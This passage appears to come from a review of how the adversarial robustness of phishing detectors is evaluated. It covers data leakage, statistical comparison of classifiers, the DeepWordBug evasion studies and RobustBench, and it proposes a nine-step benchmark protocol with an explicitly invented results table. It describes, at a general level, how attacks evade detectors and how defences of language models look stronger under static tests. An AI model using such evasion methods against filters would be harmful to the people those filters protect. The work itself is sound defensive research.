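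*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect in a neighbouring field. It concerns classifiers that turn a malicious program's bytes into an image and identify its malware family. With random splits, 17% to 18% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training data, and a standard neural network was 45.4% accurate. With a split by date, only 2.3% had a near-duplicate, and accuracy was 20.6%. The gap of about 25 points reflects both less duplication and newer malware, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

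For phishing email, the overlap can be far greater. DataPhish 2025 contains original emails together with versions rewritten by language models. Hakim and colleagues found that after a random split, 96% of the test emails had another version of the same message in the training set. This is a particular problem for robustness tests, because a detector may seem to withstand rewriting when it has only seen another version of the message in training. It would not have that advantage against a new phishing campaign.

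The date of the DataPhish 2025 collection is also misleading. Under a random split, about two thirds of its phishing test emails belong to families that closely match messages in the Nazario corpus, an older public collection. Someone who trains a detector on Nazario and tests it on DataPhish 2025 may believe that the test uses new phishing, though much of it would closely resemble the training emails.

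Kulal and colleagues did separate their mail by date. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 99.5% on mail from the same period as its training data and 84.4% on later mail. Its recall fell only from 99.4% to 93.1%, but its false positive rate, calculated from the published precision and the number of emails, rose from about 0.1% to 5.5%. These figures are for unaltered mail, so a study that splits its mail randomly and one that tests on later mail would start their attack tests from very different baselines.

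The legitimate mail in both periods came from Enron employees between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing dated from 2005 to 2024. A classifier can still partly distinguish phishing from legitimate mail by subject matter and period, a weakness similar to the one in Chen and colleagues' Enron test.

### A difference of one email

*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, July 2026) compares two classifiers on 275 altered emails. One is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which give more weight to words that are frequent in an email but rare in the collection. The other is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On ordinary mail, logistic regression was 98.6% accurate and DistilBERT 99.0%. On the altered set, logistic regression classified 176 emails correctly (64.00%) and DistilBERT 175 (63.64%).

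If the 275 emails are a random sample of the attacks one cares about, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy p is about

1.96 √[p(1 − p) / n],

where n is the number of emails. For 64% and 275 emails it is 5.7 points, so the first classifier's accuracy on a much larger set could plausibly be anywhere between 58% and 70%. To reduce the margin to one point, the researchers would have needed nearly 9,000 emails. Ahmed and Pourmoafi rightly decline to name a winner.

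Because both classifiers judged the same emails, a better comparison is possible. These are the counts:

| | DistilBERT right | DistilBERT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression right | 151 | 25 |
| Logistic regression wrong | 24 | 75 |

A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the 49 emails on which the classifiers disagreed, because the 226 on which both were right or both were wrong don't help to decide which is better. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split of 25 to 24 is as even as 49 disagreements can be.

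Pairing also narrows the uncertainty. The margin of error on the difference between the classifiers is about 5 points with the paired counts, compared with about 8 if they had judged two separate samples of 275 emails. A real difference of several points in either direction is still possible, so the result does not establish that the two are equally robust.

The benefit is greater when two classifiers make mostly the same mistakes. Suppose they disagreed on only 15 of the 275 emails, and one was right on 13 of those. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A reader who saw only their accuracies, 4 points apart with a margin of error of almost 6 points on each, might dismiss the gap as chance.

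Results can also vary between training runs, and a margin of error calculated from a single run's test emails does not include that variation. Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained each classifier once, so another run might have produced a different order. In the repeated runs by Apruzzese and colleagues, one random forest's recall under attack had a standard deviation of 17 points.

The make-up of the sample also affects the score. After training on altered emails, Chiper and Ionescu's best model was 98.6% accurate under attack on the full test set. It was 94.9% accurate on a subset of 1,000 altered emails, which they used to compare it with the language model Llama 3.2. A random subset of that size would usually score within 0.7 points of the full result. The subset was probably harder or had a different mix of mail, so its results shouldn't be compared with those from the full test.

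The 64% accuracy figures are a poor measure of evasion because most of the errors were false alarms. Of the 275 emails, 163 were phishing and 112 were legitimate. Logistic regression missed 21 phishing emails and wrongly flagged 78 legitimate ones, while DistilBERT missed 15 and flagged 85. Recall under attack was therefore 87% for logistic regression and 91% for DistilBERT. If 90% of the emails had been phishing, the same error rates would have put DistilBERT ahead on accuracy, by 84% to 81%.

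Ahmed and Pourmoafi describe the fall from about 99% to 64% as the effect of adversarial manipulation. But they did not test the classifiers on the original versions of the 275 emails, which came from a different source than the ordinary test mail. Hakim and colleagues found that a change in the source of legitimate mail can produce many false alarms without any attack, so the difference in source may explain much of the fall.

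### Three studies with DeepWordBug

All three of these email studies used DeepWordBug or changes modelled on it, so a reader might expect their results to be comparable. The table sets out the choices behind them, using one classifier from each:

| | Kulal and colleagues | Chiper and Ionescu | Ahmed and Pourmoafi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Logistic regression on word vectors | Neural network that reads characters | Logistic regression on TF-IDF features |
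| Test mail | Later than the training mail | Held-out part of a mixed collection | Separate set published in 2023 |
| Emails altered | 498 phishing | Phishing emails in a test set of 34,915 | Set of 163 phishing and 112 legitimate |
| Attack | DeepWordBug, run on the tested model | Changes based on DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug and three others, replayed |
| Limit on changes | 30 character edits | 10% of characters | Not reported |
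| Attacker's access | Full access to the model | The model's verdicts | None to the tested model |
| Accuracy before and under attack | 89.0%, 2.4% | 97.7%, 96.0% | 98.6%, 64.0% |

Accuracy falls by 87 points in the first study, 2 in the second and 35 in the third. Converting these results to recall removes one difference between the studies. The first study altered and scored only phishing, so its accuracy is already recall. In the third, recall falls by 12 points, from 98.7% to 87.1%. The second gives no separate figure for phishing, but about 47% of its collection was phishing before duplicates were removed. If the test set had the same share and its legitimate mail stayed the same, recall fell by about 3.5 points.

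The three falls are still far apart, and the different attack budgets may be one reason. A 10% limit allows 150 changes to a 1,500-character email, five times as many as a 30-edit limit, but only 20 changes to a 200-character email. Neither limit is stricter for all emails, so readers can't correct for the difference without knowing the emails' lengths.

The attacker's access also differs. Kulal and colleagues ran the attack afresh on each classifier, so it could target the words that mattered most to that classifier. Ahmed and Pourmoafi replayed emails that Gholampour and Verma had released in 2023 with a study of other models. Replayed changes are generally a weaker test, as the two studies of PhishIntention suggested. They can also favour one classifier over another. If the original attacks targeted a model of the BERT family, for example, they would probably carry over better to DistilBERT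 than to logistic regression, so DistilBERT might be more robust even if the two scored the same.

Some comparisons can still be made within each study. Ahmed and Pourmoafi's two classifiers had no detectable difference in accuracy on that set of emails. Kulal and colleagues tested five classifiers against the same attack with the same limit, so the classifiers' recall under attack can be compared if one also considers how much phishing each caught before the attack. Chiper and Ionescu's two best networks scored almost the same under attack, both rounding to 96.0%.

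These figures can't be used to rank classifiers across the studies. The largest fall occurred where the attack had full access to the tested model and was run directly against it, which is consistent with other adaptive tests. But the studies also used different mail, classifiers and budgets, so these three results can't show how much of the fall was due to that access.

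## How could evaluations be made comparable across studies?

Published guidelines already cover much of what a comparable test needs. *On Designing and Evaluating Phishing Webpage Detection Techniques for the Real World* (Marchal and Asokan, 2018) gives guidelines for phishing-page detectors, partly so that readers can compare results without bias. Marchal and Asokan wrote them after noticing that published detectors seemed almost perfect while phishing kept growing. The guidelines cover the choice of data, the measures to report and performance over time. One rule is to train on the oldest pages and test on the newest, since a random split can put copies from one phishing campaign in both sets.

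Marchal and Asokan also expected phishers to adapt and wanted detectors to withstand this. But splitting data by date doesn't specify what an attacker may change, so two teams can both split their data this way and still run attacks that aren't comparable.

Panum and colleagues added three guidelines in 2020, each in response to a problem they met while examining 18 published methods. The first, "Accessible", is to release the detector, or at least the training data or trained weights. The WhiteNet developers had not done this, so Panum and colleagues had to attack their own copy, which may have been more fragile than the original.

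Under "Explicit Attributes", developers state what their detector treats as a sign of phishing. If the model learns these signs itself, they study which inputs drive its decisions. Such a study might have shown earlier that the URL detectors Sabir and colleagues rebuilt relied on words such as "login".

The remaining guideline, "Align with Axioms", defines phishing as fraud that is cheap to repeat, impersonates somebody and induces the victim to act. A detector should look for these properties. Some detectors instead flag pages that are missing from search results, but phishing doesn't depend on a page being missing. Others read only the URL, so they can't tell whether the page asks for a password.

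Following this guideline doesn't make a detector robust. Phishpedia checks directly for impersonation, but recolouring the logo still cut its detection rate by about three quarters. The three guidelines make it easier to attack a detector and to understand the result, but they don't specify an attack budget, a false positive rate or a minimum set of attacks.

AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, brings together security companies and the laboratories that test their products. Its *Scam and Phishing Testing Guidelines* (2026) advise testers to confirm that every page is live at the time of the test, which would keep takedown notices from counting as missed phishing. They also advise testers to check for false alarms through the same channels as the attacks and to publish how they score ambiguous warnings. The guidelines include example scenarios but no common set of attacks.

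### Did later papers follow the advice?

Some studies have partly followed Marchal and Asokan's recommendations. *HTMLPhish* (Opara, Wei and Chen, 2019) cites them for the rule that test pages should be newer than training pages. The study trained a neural network on pages from one week in November 2018 and tested it on pages from a week in January 2019, with ten legitimate pages for each phishing page. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. The paper concluded that the network was ready for real use and would not need retraining for at least two months.

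With ten legitimate pages for every phishing page, a detector that accepts every page is 90.9% accurate. The other published measures are not much more informative. In November, the false positive rate was 2% and the stated recall was 98%. With that mix of pages, precision would be 83%, but the stated precision is 97%. These precision and recall figures are probably averages over both classes, in which case readers can't tell how much phishing the detector missed. Opara and colleagues did not test any evasion attack.

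*PhishSim* (2022) used a more realistic mix of pages. Its test set had 140 legitimate pages for each phishing page, and all the phishing pages in it dated from 18 February 2021 or later. The phishing pages used for training were older.

Alam and colleagues reviewed 55 website detectors, 50 of them published in 2019 or later. Nine were both designed to cope with drift and tested on newer data, 19 met one of these conditions, and 27 met neither. For 41 of the detectors, the developers measured false alarms only on popular or reputable sites. For email, *SOK: A Comprehensive Reexamination of Phishing Research from the Security Perspective* (Das and colleagues, 2019) found that researchers had stopped testing on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate messages, but still used unrealistic ratios and old data.

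These reviews suggest that voluntary guidelines were not enough to produce a common practice, though they can't show who had read the advice or why others ignored it. The organisers of a shared test can require entrants to follow such advice.

### The shared test for image classifiers

Image researchers already have a test of this kind. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed the images, the limit on changes and the attack, and ranked published classifiers by their accuracy under that attack. The largest ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allows the attacker to change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

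The attack, AutoAttack, runs four methods in sequence. Two follow the classifier's gradient, each with a different measure of error. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. The last, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's scores. Each later method is tried only on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the classifier mislabel, so a classifier gets credit for an image only if all four methods fail. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so entrants can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

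Entrants to Croce and colleagues' benchmark must describe their method in a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers, who run the attack themselves. The benchmark excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, give randomly varying answers, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. Such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust.

AutoAttack can still overestimate a classifier's accuracy under attack. One classifier had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Unusually, Square Attack lowered accuracy much further than the gradient methods did, although it uses less information. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient methods.

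Outsiders can also submit stronger attacks to the RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. On the April 2026 leaderboard, a classifier called MeanSparse had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.3%, but an attack adapted to its extra processing step reduced this to 73.1% and moved it to second place. MeanSparse had not triggered the warning. Another classifier was fifth under AutoAttack alone and sixteenth after an outside attack.

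The organisers had learned from earlier attempts. A site called RobustML relied entirely on volunteers to attack the listed defences, and too few did. Two contests at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had fixed deadlines, so they could compare only the defences available at the time.

The leaderboard gives each robust classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, but not the accuracy of the same design without the defence. Bunzel (2026) tried to fill this gap in *VanillaBench* by comparing 184 of the 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the ranking. About half of these comparisons used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one.

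### What would work for messages and pages

Organisers of a phishing test can easily adopt several parts of this approach, such as running the same attacks on every entry, counting the worst result for each item and publishing the best attack known so far. They can also use the warning rule, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse. It would have flagged results in *SpacePhish*, where two detectors did better against the better-informed attacker.

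The conditions for entering Croce and colleagues' ranking do not suit a phishing test, because they would exclude every random forest, the versions of Phishpedia and PhishIntention with rounded activations, and many detectors built on language models. A phishing test has to admit these detectors and attack them with methods that need only their scores or verdicts. Croce and colleagues consider such methods weaker in general, so the phishing ranking would be less reliable than theirs. However, the score-based attack by Montaruli and colleagues shows that these methods can be strong enough for a phishing test.

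A phishing test needs recent data, because phishing examples go out of date in a way that photographs of cats don't. It also needs a limit on false positives, which are not a special concern for image benchmarks.

One of the CheckThat! 2024 shared tasks on misinformation, held at the European evaluation conference CLEF, is a precedent for text. Entrants altered texts to change the verdicts of the organisers' classifiers. An altered text scored zero if the verdict stayed the same. Otherwise, its score was its similarity in meaning to the original multiplied by its similarity in spelling. Like MLSEC, the task ranked attackers instead of defences.

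This scoring discourages paraphrase. A paraphrased message with a similarity of 0.9 in meaning and 0.4 in spelling would score 0.36, while a misspelled one with 0.9 in meaning and 0.95 in spelling would score about 0.86. But a phisher has no reason to stay close to the original wording, so a phishing test could drop the spelling term and check whether the message still makes the same fraudulent request.

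### A protocol in nine steps

The following protocol combines these parts. The middle column of the table shows existing practice, and the right-hand column proposed additions. Nobody has yet tested the whole combination.

| Step | Existing practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A separate track for each input type | RobustBench has a ranking for each limit on changes | The attacker may alter everything the detector reads |
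| 2. Dated data, split by time | Marchal and Asokan; *PhishSim*; Dalton and colleagues | A middle period for setting thresholds |
| 3. A fixed false positive rate | The 1% ceiling in the Android malware contest | Report the rate actually reached on the test data |
| 4. Stated edits and a validity check | Identical appearance in MLSEC | People read a sample of the successful evasions |
| 5. Several attack budgets | The survival rate of Allagan and colleagues | An item lost at one budget stays lost at larger ones |
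| 6. A common static attack set | The published PhishOracle pages | A public part and a hidden part |
| 7. An adaptive attack on the whole system | Roh and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues | A minimum effort and a published log |
| 8. Attackers from outside the team | MLSEC; RobustBench | Human effort goes to the leading entries first |
| 9. Access for other researchers | Panum and colleagues; RobustBench | A query interface where the code must stay private |

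### Data and thresholds

Email text, SMS, URLs, HTML and screenshots each need their own track. A detector that reads both URLs and screenshots would enter a combined track, where the attacker can alter both. If the attacker could alter only the screenshot, the detector might score well just because the URL couldn't be changed. Too many tracks would leave few entrants in each, so organisers could start with HTML, for which large collections of dated samples already exist.

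Within each track, the oldest items would be used for training, the next oldest for setting thresholds and the newest for testing. The organisers would remove near-copies that appear across these three sets and check that every phishing page was live when they captured it.

Some errors would remain, and developers should be able to dispute them. AMTSO advises testers who find a disputed item unsuitable to remove it from everyone's results. This treats the entrants equally but can raise all their scores, since developers are likely to dispute pages their classifiers missed but not unsuitable pages their classifiers flagged. Organisers could limit this bias by also reviewing a random sample of undisputed items.

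The developers would set their thresholds on legitimate items from the middle period, aiming for a false positive rate of, say, 1%. The organisers would then report the false positive rate on the test items, which may differ from the target. A stricter target needs far more legitimate items. With 10,000 legitimate items, a detector whose true rate is 1% would usually raise between 80 and 120 false alarms. One whose true rate is 0.1% would usually raise between 4 and 16, too few to distinguish it reliably from a detector with half that rate. With 100,000 items, a detector with a 0.1% rate would usually raise about 80 to 120.

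Some detectors, including many built on language models, give a verdict without a score, so their developers can't adjust the threshold. The organisers could measure such a detector's false positive rate and adjust the score-based detectors' thresholds to match it for that comparison.

### Edits and budgets

Each track needs a list of permitted edits and a check that the fraud still works. The automatic part of the check should run during the attack, so that the search rejects any broken page and continues. If the organisers discard broken pages only afterwards, they can't tell whether the attacker could have found a working one, and the detector may look stronger than it is.

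People would then read a random sample of the successful evasions. Suppose 300 emails from an attack evade a detector, and readers reject 20 of a sample of 100. About 240 of the 300 are probably usable, with a plausible range of 217 to 263. Reading all 300 would remove the uncertainty and would be worth the time for a set of this size.

A single attack budget can favour one detector by accident, so the organisers should test several budgets and publish recall at each. An item that evades a detector with five edits should also count as missed when ten are allowed. This rule would prevent recall from rising with the budget, which happened in Apruzzese and Subrahmanian's test. The organisers should set separate limits on the number of queries, because an attacker with 10 attempts and one with 10,000 may make the same kind of edit.

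If a detector can give different verdicts on the same email, the organisers should also run it several times on each one and report how often its verdict changes. When such a detector catches an email 90% of the time and a phisher sends it to ten people, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 65%, assuming the verdicts are independent.

### The common attack set

A static attack set is the part of the protocol that takes the least effort. Every team can run the same altered items, and failing on them is enough to show that a detector is weak. A good result is little evidence of robustness by itself, since static tests made most of the 12 language-model defences examined by Nasr and colleagues look stronger than they were.

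Developers will also tune their detectors to any test set they can see. A hidden set that includes kinds of edit missing from the public one would show how much of the improvement from tuning carries over to unfamiliar edits. However, the organisers would have to run every entry or operate a server, and developers couldn't examine their detectors' mistakes on the hidden set.

Even a hidden test set leaks information if teams can submit repeatedly and see their scores. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 50%, and the hidden set contains 1,000 phishing emails. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will score about 54% by luck. Similar versions share most of their errors, so the real gain from luck would be smaller, but the organisers should still limit the number of submissions.

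Both parts of the set will become outdated, and the organisers would have to replace them, perhaps once a year. A drop in score from 70% one year to 60% the next could then mean a worse detector or a harder test. To tell which, the organisers would need to run some of the previous year's detectors on the new set, which requires keeping old software working.

Released attacks may also help criminals. AMTSO recommends that testers host their phishing pages in isolation, with forms that neither store nor send what a visitor enters. This makes a page safer to share but can change the test, because some detectors examine where a form sends its data. The organisers could instead direct the forms to their own server, which would discard everything. They could also let only approved researchers access finished emails and working pages that evade current filters, but they would have to vet people,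 and fewer outsiders could check the results.

### Adaptive and outside attackers

For the adaptive attack, the developers would target the complete system, including any spelling correction, image resizing or blocklist that a user would have. They would publish the number of queries, the settings and how the success rate changed during the attack. If the rate is still rising when the attack stops, the attack was too short. For example, Roh and colleagues' attack on PhishIntention's object detector succeeded about twice as often after 400 rounds as after 100.

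People with no stake in the defence should then try to break it, though this is the hardest part to fund. Automated attackers such as the one in *AgentPhishing* cost less and can run against every entry, but the contest held by Nasr and colleagues suggests that they find fewer successful attacks.

A compromise is to run the automated attack on every entry and pay human attackers to test only the leaders and any entry that triggers the warning. This creates a new bias, because a detector in fourth place could overtake the first three just because no person had attacked it. The organisers would therefore have to assign human attackers to each new leader until the detector in first place had faced the same effort as those it had overtaken. They should also publish how many hours people spent attacking each entry.

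### Filters that stay closed

Other researchers can do most with the full code and weights, which let them calculate gradients and test each component. A company that can't release these could let the organisers query a fixed version of its filter during the test. The organisers would see what an outside attacker sees, but would have to trust that customers get the same version. Croce and colleagues let entrants withhold their model temporarily if they run AutoAttack themselves, but mark those results as unverified. A phishing ranking could mark closed filters the same way.

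Testers can examine some commercial products without the company's help, as Pourmohamad and colleagues did with Chrome. In one of AMTSO's scenarios, testers put a new imitation phishing page online and visit it every hour with each product until all of them block it or 72 hours pass. This measures the protection customers get. But many products rely on reputation, and a new test page has none. The test also can't be repeated on the same page once the products detect it.

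Results for a closed filter should include the test date, because the company can change the filter at any time. *PhishTime*, which measures anti-phishing blocklists continually, offers a model for repeated testing. Repeating the tests would show whether protection was improving, but each round would require new domains and pages.

### A specimen results table

All the numbers below are invented. The example compares two email filters on the same 1,000 phishing emails and 10,000 legitimate ones, and includes filter A both with and without its defence. Each email in the static set has at most five changed words. Recall under attack counts an email as missed if the filter missed it in that row or an earlier one.

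| Invented result | A, no defence | A, with defence | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate on test mail | 0.98% | 1.03% | 0.96% |
| Recall without attack | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Recall, common static set | 71% | 88% | 80% |
| Recall, adaptive attack, up to 5 words | 62% | 79% | 76% |
| Recall, adaptive attack, up to 10 words | 41% | 60% | 66% |
| Recall, adaptive attack, up to 20 words | 18% | 31% | 52% |
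| Recall, after outside attackers, up to 20 words | 15% | 22% | 47% |
| Evasions judged unusable, in a sample of 100 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

On the static set, filter A with its defence scores 8 points higher than filter B, and the defence seems to add 17 points of recall. After the outside attack, B is ahead by 25 points, and A's defence adds only 7. When there is no attack, A scores 3 points lower with the defence than without it.

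Which filter is better depends on how much rewriting an attacker will do. When the attacker changes five words, filter A leads filter B by only 3 points, so the organisers should also publish how many emails each filter caught that the other missed, to allow a paired test.
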